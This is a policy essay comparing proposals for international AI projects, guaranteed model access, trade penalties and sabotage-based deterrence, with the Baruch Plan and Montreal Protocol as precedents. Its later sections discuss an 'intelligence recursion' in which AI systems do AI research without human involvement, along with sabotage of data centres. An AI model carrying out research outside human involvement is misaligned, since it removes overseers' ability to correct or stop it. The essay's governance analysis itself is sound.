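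Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks all of them risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the United States would make decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. The main computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield gives no formula for dividing the profits, though he expects companies to earn a return and the United States to get first access and the largest benefit.

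Allies might still get access to the model. In one version of the plan, they would use it through an API. In another, the partnership would send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. Inspectors would watch for copying and dangerous modifications, much as they monitor low-enriched uranium sent from an enrichment plant to power stations abroad. Under the second version, an ally could have a working copy of the model but no vote, whereas a founder in the Forethought plan would have a vote and an encrypted fragment of the model. The working copy is probably better for a government worried about losing service.

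Belfield thinks allies would accept a junior role because their alternative is worse. They could try to build their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence against China, so they would find it hard to defy the US. Threatening to build their own project gives the allies some influence over the terms, though perhaps not much. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. A partner with only a right to be consulted could be shut out in the same way.

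The partnership would absorb its competitors by controlling chips rather than banning their work. Manufacturers would sell it the newest chips first, and eventually perhaps exclusively, while everyone else got older ones. China would stay outside. Belfield thinks a joint project with it is neither feasible nor desirable, given the risk of espionage.

Belfield argues that China would find an allied project less threatening than a purely American one. A president could hardly prepare a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to cooperate, and the project would produce risk assessments and training schedules whose redacted versions it could share with China. An adversary that can't win the race can accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten to use force, and Belfield hopes such reassurance would steer it towards an agreement. The reassurance might make China less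 likely to attack the project, but it would give China no reason to stop its own, since China would have no vote, profits or access.

### A separate project for middle powers

The November 2025 *Blueprint* from the Oxford Martin School argues that bridge powers, its term for countries that neither the United States nor China would treat as equals, face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on foreign models, the provider can cut them off, copy their data or raise its prices. If they avoid foreign models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. A joint project would give them access to a model that no foreign government could withdraw.

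The *Blueprint* leaves most of the terms to the founders. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences either equally or in proportion to what they put in. Member states would oversee managers with enough freedom to act quickly, but the *Blueprint* gives no voting formula. The founders would also decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish its weights.

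| | MAGIC | Forethought's plan | Belfield's partnership | The *Blueprint* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may join** | All states | Nine founders, then other states; companies may invest | US allies and Western companies | Middle powers |
| **Votes** | No rule given | By equity; US holds 52% | US decides, allies consulted | No rule given |
| **Profits** | "Equitably" among members | Mostly by investment | No formula; US benefits most | Equal or by contribution |
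| **Weights** | Held by the consortium | Encrypted and split among founders | In the US, perhaps also with licensed allied bodies | Founders decide |
| **China** | Possible co-sponsor | May join, but not as a founder | Excluded | Not a member |

The *Blueprint* works against consolidation because it would add another frontier developer for a regime to restrain. If the founders published the weights, no treaty could recall them. Even a well-guarded project would give its members a better alternative to joining a single consolidated project, so the United States would have to offer them more to join.

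That could also be an argument for building it. The *Blueprint* expects the project's models to provide valuable leverage in future negotiations, and Forethought suggests that middle powers could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European joint venture that broke into the American-dominated market for airliners. Middle powers might then trade their project for votes in a larger one. But by then their project would have staff, contracts and political supporters, and governments might not want to close it.

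The threat also has to be believable. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, while the United States had 1,079,000 and China 231,000. The European Union plans five large data centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, but the United States and China will keep expanding too. The *Blueprint* projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Most importantly, the project would in practice run on American-designed chips, so an American-led regime could stop it by restricting chip exports, unless the project's members were prepared to withhold their own chipmaking equipment in return.

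### What the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union

A government with a monopoly on a dangerous technology has once before proposed international ownership to its main rival. The United States did so in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other experts to design a system of international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the experts concluded inspections alone would not be enough, because states that kept their own mines and enrichment plants could too easily turn them to military use.

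Their report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that processed the ore, and only it could carry out work with military uses. States could run power reactors on fuel supplied by the authority, which the experts believed was unsuitable for bombs. The authority would spread its facilities across several countries, so that no side would have a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The Forethought plan distributes its data centres for a similar reason, but only among the founders, whereas the 1946 balance was also meant to reassure the Soviet Union.

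The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages. The Soviet Union would give up a national bomb programme and in return get a part in the authority and its research, peaceful nuclear energy, and eventually an end to the American monopoly.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, kept the idea of an international authority but made these terms harsher, removing much of what might have made it acceptable to Moscow. His plan, presented on 14 June 1946, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked its own punishment. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls the plan revolutionary. Punishment was to be "immediate, swift, and sure", and might include an atomic attack. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium resources and left more of the mining and refining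 to private industry.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. The United States refused because it would have had to disarm before any system of control had been shown to work. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had effectively failed.

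One Soviet objection was to the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs and would surrender them only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that under the plan it would have to give up both first. The United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information.

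Soviet officials also doubted that the authority would be truly international. The United States and its allies had a majority at the United Nations, and the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such organisation to be American in practice. Inspections were also a risk, because they could reveal targets for an American preventive strike and weaken a government that depended on secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring system that would have given the Americans enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their existence.

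Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin wanted his own bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which examines documents from Stalin's files. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Molotov, responded to American criticism that the Soviet proposal lacked international controls by suggesting permanent international inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But Holloway warns that their cables don't show that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin also needed a reasonable-looking alternative to the American plan to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

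The United States wasn't eager for a compromise either. It was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, officials never considered concessions on the overall proposal. Many of them also believed the US nuclear monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The United States overestimated its lead and saw little need to offer more. The Soviet Union, which had correctly expected to succeed alone, tested a bomb in August 1949.

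### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan faced several obstacles and that removing just one would not have saved it. Clearer policy and more skilful diplomacy would probably have made no difference. They think success would have required a very different history, such as one in which the two powers had equal military strength, had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or were far more afraid of an arms race.

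Another of their conditions is that the Soviet Union might have settled for junior status. This is a serious problem for Forethought's plan, which would give China that status. MAGIC would be closer to equal, but the United States would have to give up a lead it currently values, and in 1946 it was unwilling to give up its nuclear lead without strong guarantees.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find the episode encouraging because an idea that would have seemed naive a few years earlier became the official policy of the only country with the bomb. This happened partly because the war had discredited ordinary politics and scientists campaigned for the idea. Even people who distrusted the Soviet Union supported international control, though often only while it required little sacrifice from the United States. Because this is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to study how governments behaved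 rather than treat the outcome as a forecast.

### How proponents reply

Forethought proposes starting the project without China. The Baruch Plan needed Soviet consent before anything could happen, whereas a group of allies that controls most of the chip supply could found a project first and invite China later. In the meantime, the project's rewards and trade penalties would apply to countries that stayed out. This makes the project much easier to launch, but China's decision would then depend mostly on trade and on how threatening the project looked, and much less on the offer of a minority share.

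Forethought also expects governments to behave differently once they believe AGI is close. A state that expected to lose all its power might accept arrangements that seem absurd today. But the same belief would make winning more valuable, and a government that thought it had a good chance of winning might speed up instead. Stalin sped up the Soviet atomic programme after Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do.

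There are better reasons to think the nuclear comparison is too pessimistic. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that AI has far more economic potential than nuclear energy had in the 1940s, so a share of the profits should be worth more. They also think today's great powers have interests that conflict less sharply than those of the United States and the Soviet Union did, and know more about each other. Other differences make agreement harder. Private companies around the world develop AI, monitoring it would disrupt more of the economy, and its dangers are less obvious than a destroyed city. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from building more, but nobody has identified a similar point at which better AI stops being useful in a conflict.

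*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. It argues that this loss of sovereignty is largely symbolic in arms control, and that an AI agreement should include measures to make it politically easier to accept. It also points to the SALT agreements, which limited some US and Soviet nuclear weapons from 1972 and prepared the way for deeper cuts.

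The loss would have been concrete for Stalin, who would have had to show foreigners his uranium and stop his bomb programme. SALT shows that bitter rivals can agree to restrain themselves, but it came after the Soviet Union had built an arsenal comparable to the American one, and it let each side keep command of its own weapons. It is therefore a better precedent for setting matching limits on two national AI programmes than for merging them.

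## The case for guaranteed access to the leading models

Most states have no frontier programme to merge and no plan to start one. Their governments want to use the models for tasks such as writing software, helping doctors diagnose patients or finding weak points in a power company's network. Dennis and colleagues observe that most people will almost certainly never need to develop a system from scratch to benefit from AI. If that is also true of governments, a regime could persuade them to stay out of frontier development by guaranteeing them access to the leading models. The leading state would give up much less than under joint ownership, because it could give other countries access without giving them a vote.

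However, a national programme gives a government more than the use of a model. The government can run its own model on secret documents, adapt it to local languages and laws, keep using it during a dispute with Washington, and bargain with it. An ordinary subscription offers little of this, so the case for guaranteed access depends on how much of these benefits a guarantee could provide.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

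*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposes an early design called the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would give its members access to advanced AI. The Collaborative could develop its own systems, but that is so expensive that it could instead buy access from existing developers or pay them to build what members need.

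One proposed template for guaranteed access is Gavi, an international partnership that negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies to supply vaccines to poorer countries. Another is the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose normal supply fails. A state that trusts the reserve has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. Guaranteed access to AI would work the same way, with a dependable supply replacing the ability to produce it.

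The first of the Collaborative's two purposes would be to reach people whom commercial developers serve badly. A company's model may handle the local language poorly or cost too much. Companies also often restrict access to stop customers from imitating their models, which rules out some useful applications. The Collaborative could commission more suitable systems, set fairer prices, and pay for training and infrastructure.

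The second purpose, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is to reward restraint. Countries could get membership and safe technology in return for regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military development. Members could also use the technology defensively, to study new threats early and repair critical infrastructure before someone attacked it. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral group of states with powerful AI might calm a race between the great powers, since falling behind would matter less.

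Ho and colleagues have doubts about both purposes of the Collaborative. Preparing poorer countries to use the technology could cost so much that other kinds of aid would do more good. And because powerful systems may be dangerous and easy to copy, the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, which may be the states whose restraint a regime most needs. They conclude that it is unclear whether the Collaborative could control technology powerful enough to affect international stability.

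### What the terms of access decide

Ho and colleagues leave the terms of access open, but a government would need to know them before it gave up anything in return.

The provider has to decide whether to share a general model or a narrow one. A narrow medical model is easier to test, and the recipient would struggle to use it for anything else. But a health ministry's diagnostic tool doesn't help the tax office or the army, so a government that received several narrow tools might still want a general model of its own.

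The model's age matters because models lose value quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a state could match a $100 million model for about $10 million two years later. Many governments could make their own equivalent of a sufficiently old model, if the regime allowed it.

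The provider can reduce the risk of misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running a second program that screens its answers. These filters would interfere most with the work of security agencies, whose requests can look like an attacker's. The provider could loosen the filters for approved government teams, but it would then have to trust those teams.

Monitoring creates a similar conflict. If the provider watches requests as they arrive, it can stop misuse early, but it also learns what a foreign government is working on. Few governments would use a model on an American server to prepare for trade talks with the United States if the server recorded every question. Occasional audits would reveal less to the provider but might catch misuse too late.

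The provider also chooses whether it can later withdraw the model. It can if it offers structured access, meaning use through a monitored connection that the provider can limit or cut off, but not if it hands over the weights.

Finally, the offer may or may not include compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, a single copy would fill the memory of 38 Nvidia H100 chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would still need 19. Many governments could afford that, but it would exceed the limit of 16 H100s in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so a state bound by those rules couldn't run even one copy outside a monitored facility.

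When a recipient runs a model on the provider's chips, the provider can slow the service or limit how many copies run at once. A guarantee that doesn't specify speed and volume could leave a country with access to the best model but too little capacity to run its hospitals on it.

### Three offers compared

Suppose a country of 50 million people has agreed not to train frontier models. It wants AI for its hospitals, its tax office and the agency that defends its computer networks. The provider could offer it one of three packages, with these invented terms:

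- **Same-day structured access:** the country can use each new model through a monitored connection on the day the provider's own customers get it.
- **Older weights:** the country receives a copy of a year-old model and keeps it in a guarded data centre on its own territory.
- **Reserved compute:** the country gets the use of 10,000 H100 chips in the provider's data centres, where it may run any permitted model but may not train large ones.

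| | Same-day access | Older weights | Reserved compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the country can do** | Use the newest model for anything the filters allow | Run the model on secret data and adapt it | Run many copies of permitted models, including free ones |
| **What it keeps after a cut-off** | Software and research it has already produced | The model, for as long as its chips last | Its data and adapted models, but no chips to run them |
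| **What the provider risks** | Misuse and imitation | Theft and removal of safeguards | Secret training, and the loss of scarce chips |

Same-day access would be the most useful package while relations were good, especially for network defenders, who may face attackers with the newest models. But if the provider cut the connection, every service that relied on it would stop at once. The provider's risk is fairly small because it can block a customer that misuses the model, though it might not notice one that collected large numbers of answers to train its own model. This technique, called distillation, would let a country rebuild part of the capability it had promised not to develop.

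If a country held year-old weights, nothing would change on the day of a cut-off, but a year later its model would be two years old. The provider would have to worry about theft from the start, because a copy abroad would give thieves another target, guarded by people the provider hadn't chosen. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a developer could probably stop cybercrime groups and disloyal staff. Protection against the most capable states requires the highest levels. The provider could put the weights in sealed hardware that needed regular permission to run, but it could then cut the country off by withholding that permission.

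The 10,000 chips reserved for the country could hold about 260 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each copy can serve many users. Dennis and colleagues distinguish two ways to rent out such capacity. The provider can give customers direct use of the machines, which suits skilled users who want to build their own systems, or it can supply a platform with the tools already installed. A platform would make secret training harder but tie the country to the provider's software.

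If the country used the machines directly, the provider could borrow a method that Belfield describes for auditing data centres. Auditors send coded challenges to random chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn whether a chip is in use without seeing what it computes. This method would expose activity on chips that were supposed to be idle, but it could not distinguish a training run from permitted work such as answering doctors' questions, so the provider would probably also have to limit how fast the chips could exchange data.

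A combination of packages would suit the country better than any single one. The country could rely on same-day access for most work and keep a copy of an older model at home in case the connection failed, much as a state with a reliable uranium supplier might still value the fuel bank. The provider would then bear the risks of both arrangements.

### What states can already buy

These packages can persuade a government only if they offer more than it could get without joining. Commercial access is already wide. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its API in 185 of the 193 member states of the United Nations. The exceptions were China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela, and the API was also unavailable in Hong Kong. Google's Gemini API had similar coverage, except that it was available in Venezuela but not in Afghanistan or Myanmar.

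Anthropic went further in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), barring businesses more than half owned by companies from places such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. It had already closed its services to companies based in Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

For most countries, then, a guarantee would mainly add a promise that this access will continue. That promise has some value, since a US order in June 2026 cut off foreign users. A lower price would also help. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month. That was around 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia.

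The excluded countries would gain more from ordinary access, but American companies least want to serve them. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that Chinese companies could use its models for military purposes or for distillation. China's signing a treaty would not remove these concerns. Exclusion has also encouraged China to develop its own models, so regaining access would now be worth less to it than if it had never lost access.

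### What states can download

Governments can also use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some of the best come from China, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. A month later it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind.

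Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

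Estimates of how far open models lag behind the same closed model can vary considerably with the tests used. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind closed models when it came out in July 2024, which implies that it had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis used different tests and concluded that open models matched GPT-4o only in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. A government should therefore test the models on its own work before deciding how much a few months' lead is worth.

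The price difference is easier to measure. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on one index against Kimi's 55. The usage that Dennis and colleagues priced at $18 would cost $12 on Moonshot's service, which is still a lot for an Ethiopian household but little for most ministries.

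A state that used Moonshot's service would depend on a Chinese company instead of an American one. It can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model on its own chips, where nobody can cut off its access or read its queries. This gives the state the privacy and permanence that structured access lacks, and it doesn't have to promise anything in return.

Governments that distrust Chinese software can use Amazon's Ergo, an American model that was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison of 3 December. An offer of year-old weights would be nearly worthless now, because any state could download something newer. Same-day access would still put a state some months ahead of the models it could download. That lead probably matters little to a tax office, but it could matter a great deal to network defenders.

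Reserved compute is different because free weights make it more useful. A country that can download an excellent model but can't afford enough chips to run it has a strong reason to want reserved compute. For poorer countries in particular, chips, electricity and trained staff may be a better offer from a regime than permission to use a model.

### How free models change the decision to join

Free models reduce what a state loses by refusing to join, but they also make joining safer, because a state can still download one if the regime lets it down. The earlier example of a middle power shows how these effects compare. In that example, which used invented numbers, joining was worth 41 and the outside option 28.5.

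Now suppose free models add 10 to what the state has if it refuses and fails to reach the frontier alone, and also add 10 if it joins and the provider breaks its promise. The value of joining rises to 43, and the value of refusing rises to 37.5. Refusing gains more because the state has a 90 percent chance of failing alone and expects only a 20 percent chance of a broken promise. The state would still join, but the gap between the two values is much smaller. If free models added 18 instead of 10, it would refuse.

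The effect would be weaker for a state that trusted the provider less, since it would value a fallback more. A regime could even gain from letting members keep downloaded models as insurance, if it judged those models safe enough.

### When access would be worth more

Access would become more valuable if the gap between closed and open models widened. Current figures may already understate that gap, because Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A consolidated project could keep its systems private for longer while it tested them, and perhaps use them to speed up its own research. If the project got two years ahead of the best model a state could download, guaranteed prompt access would be far more attractive than it is today.

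The project could create such a gap deliberately by keeping its best models off the open market. But it would then have to share some of the models it withheld, and it might be withholding them because they were dangerous. A provider may therefore be least willing to offer access when outsiders would value it most. A narrow or heavily filtered version could reduce this problem, but would lack some of the capabilities that made the model worth having.

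The supply of free models also depends on China. If China joined a regime that banned frontier training outside the project, companies such as Moonshot could no longer train and publish better models. Existing copies would keep working, but they would fall further behind the project's models, and other states would have more reason to accept guaranteed access. While China stays out, its companies can keep giving those states a cheap alternative. Offering access therefore gives a regime more influence over smaller states once China has joined, but it does little to persuade China to join.

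## The case against relying on offers

Grants, minority shares and guaranteed access look more attractive to a state without a frontier programme than to China. Some critics doubt that a larger offer would persuade China, because great powers have rarely traded away military strength. Others think that treaties hold mainly because members punish outsiders, or that the benefits would spread dangerous technology or make poorer states dependent on the giver.

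### What great powers have agreed to give up

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviews arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Three treaties might seem to be exceptions.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. But these weapons could harm the side that used them, and the great powers already had a better deterrent in nuclear weapons. British analysts concluded at the time that biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect" next to the hydrogen bomb. The ban also denied poorer states a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The convention has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union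 violated it.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in space but not to develop them, and few people then thought fighting in space would be effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would have cost a lot without changing the balance between the superpowers. The United States withdrew from the treaty once the technology began to look workable.

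Smaller states have accepted much tighter limits than great powers have, above all in the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this is because a small state can rely on a great power's security guarantee, which may protect it better than its own weapons would, especially if its neighbours would arm in response. Nobody can offer China or the United States a comparable guarantee. Great powers have also refused inspections as invasive as those they expect of others, because inspections carry security risks.

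Emery-Xu and colleagues treat benefits as compensation for states outside a small club of leading powers. The club keeps the technology, agrees on norms for using it, and helps other states benefit from it economically. China would belong to this club, but a consolidation regime would ask it to accept the treatment that the NPT reserved for weaker states. Michel Justen concedes in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that China might require power sharing.

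The historical claim is hard to refute partly because a critic can explain away any limit that great powers have signed, by saying afterwards that the weapon was not very useful or that they had something better. The claim also rests on a small number of real tests, because few weapons have been both powerful and irreplaceable. Nuclear weapons may be the only clear example. Still, the regime's designers can't point to one success, which is a bad sign for the regime.

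Even if the claim is right, it counts against benefits more than against offers in general. A rival would need a substitute for the security its own programme provides, and some offers might supply one. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe research into training runs that could start only if several states entered a digital key. They also suggest putting an international project's data centres somewhere that every major power could attack, so that each would have a crude off switch. China could then stop the project on its own and would not need to trust a promise. Neither method is proven, since the first depends on cryptography that may not work and the second on missiles getting past the project's defences.

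A state that doesn't know whether it will win a race has reason to prefer rules that protect the loser, but that reason weakens as the state becomes more confident of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that if either the United States or China had a significant lead, it would be hard to offer that country enough to give it up. They are more hopeful about a future in which developers learn to control some class of powerful systems reliably, because riskier systems might then add only a little capability and states would lose less by forgoing them.

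### How trade penalties helped to save the ozone layer

Another objection is that when states do give up valuable technology, they do so because of the penalties for staying out. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans.

According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note about the negotiations for a plastics treaty, environmental treaties have to give outsiders a reason to join and stop them from benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing. A country outside the Montreal Protocol would have benefited from a healthier ozone layer while its factories kept making CFCs, perhaps for customers whose own suppliers had stopped. The protocol's members therefore agreed to restrict trade in the controlled substances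 with non-members. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points to similar rules in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste.

The protocol also pays developing countries for the extra cost of replacing the chemicals, through a Multilateral Fund that members agreed to in 1990. The economist Scott Barrett has studied how such penalties and payments work together. No government can force a sovereign state to sign a treaty, so in his account a successful treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each state does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating.

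A simple condition shows how the two parts interact. A country joins if

m × T + F > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves 30 by staying out and would lose 40 if all its trading partners joined and restricted trade. If its loss is proportional to the share of its trade that goes to members, it holds out until that share reaches 75 percent. A payment of 15 for joining lowers the threshold to 37.5 percent. Each country that joins also raises the share for the others, so a payment that wins over the first few can start a chain in which later members join mostly to avoid the trade restrictions.

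India's decision fits this account. It had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted the protocol. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the protocol offered help paying for the phase-out. Because India had both reasons to sign, its case can't show that the trade restrictions alone would have been enough. It does suggest that the payments would have had less effect if India could have kept selling CFCs to every country. Barrett contrasts this with 2015, when India announced plans to double its coal production shortly before signing the Paris climate agreement and other countries did nothing in response.

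Advocates of offers can reply that Montreal supports them, since the fund was part of the bargain, and that the protocol required much less than a consolidation regime would. Industry found replacements for CFCs, so a country could comply and still have refrigerators, which made C in the formula fairly small. For a rival that believes frontier AI will decide who dominates the next century, C is enormous. China also has a huge home market and can retaliate, so the penalty would hurt China less and be more expensive for the states that impose it.

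Like benefits, trade penalties therefore work best on states that depend on others. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett et al., Project Syndicate, 2024) calls for narrower, binding agreements modeled on the Montreal Protocol. A narrow AI agreement would restrict trade in only a few goods, such as advanced chips. Members would find that easier to enforce than a general trade war, but the penalty would also be smaller.

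### Is there anything to withhold?

Penalties and conditional benefits both require members to control an input that outsiders can't get elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no such input. The article describes the nuclear system as an export cartel. Bombs and reactors need plutonium or enriched uranium, which few states can supply, so suppliers can give fuel to some customers and refuse others. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and export controls encourage customers to find alternatives.

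The article identifies two further differences between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, but AI could be useful in almost every industry, so restrictions would affect far more ordinary business. And even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, while AI's value rises gradually with its performance. If freely available models slightly behind the frontier can handle most business and military tasks, states have less need for the chips a regime controls. The article argues for regulating AI through standards bodies, with the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models.

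Because AI's military value rises gradually with capability, a state that accepted a slightly older model would lose only part of the benefit, so a smaller offer should be enough to secure its restraint. But the state would also gain something from every small violation, whereas a nuclear programme is worth much less until it can produce a bomb.

Defenders of the nuclear model can answer that a temporary chokepoint may be enough. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give the controlling country time before competitors catch up, and a regime could use that time to negotiate. The article also allows that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Consolidation is meant to address that possibility. Standards bodies may suit ordinary AI products, but they have no obvious way to stop a government from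 building a system it hopes will make it dominant.

### Sabotage instead of offers

If a rival won't accept payment and can get around trade controls, the remaining form of pressure is force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any project that looked likely to give its rival superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The attacks could range from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. The idea is that no one would try to build superintelligence if they expected such an attack.

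*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons fast enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. Russia, for example, could not rely on an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use. A rival would therefore see such a project as a threat to its survival. It would also have the means to act, because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the chip supply for months or years.

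Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the gravest threats to an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. States would start with milder interference and escalate in steps, giving the other side time to see that it was approaching a limit. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, this scheme relies on attacking a project before it succeeds. The threat can work even if the targeted state can't prove who sabotaged its project.

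Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the argument that countries will forcibly prevent rivals from racing to superintelligence. If that is true, China would want to sabotage an American-led project, which is a problem for consolidation itself as well as for offers. The threat of sabotage also makes refusing an offer more attractive, because China could keep its own programme and still slow the project down. It would then have less need to accept restraint in exchange for safety.

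Some critics question whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on protection and could expect harsher measures if it refused to negotiate. They also believe the threat would push even a state determined to race towards less risky methods.

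The earlier example of a rival shows how an offer could solve this problem for a consolidation regime. The rival refused an offer worth 41 because racing was worth 69. If the threat of sabotage cuts its chance of success from 40 to 10 percent, racing is worth only 28.5, and the rival accepts the offer. Without the offer, stopping would bring it only the 15 that failure is worth, so it would still race despite the threat, unless the attack did damage beyond the loss of the programme.

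These numbers are for the case where the leader continues while the rival stops. Under MAIM, both sides would hold back, so restraint would be worth more than simple failure. Mutual deterrence is therefore easier to accept than a one-sided bargain, but it also requires giving up the central project.

The other major criticism, made in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that deterrence risks military escalation, though the paper agrees that it could slow both sides. If developers made their projects resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with ballistic missile strikes, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A consolidation regime would make this worse, because it would need to guard its model weights closely, and much of the security that prevents theft also prevents sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race itself,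 and that states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. They advise states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Timing is also a problem. David Abecassis, who worked on the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest it would take months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if necessary.

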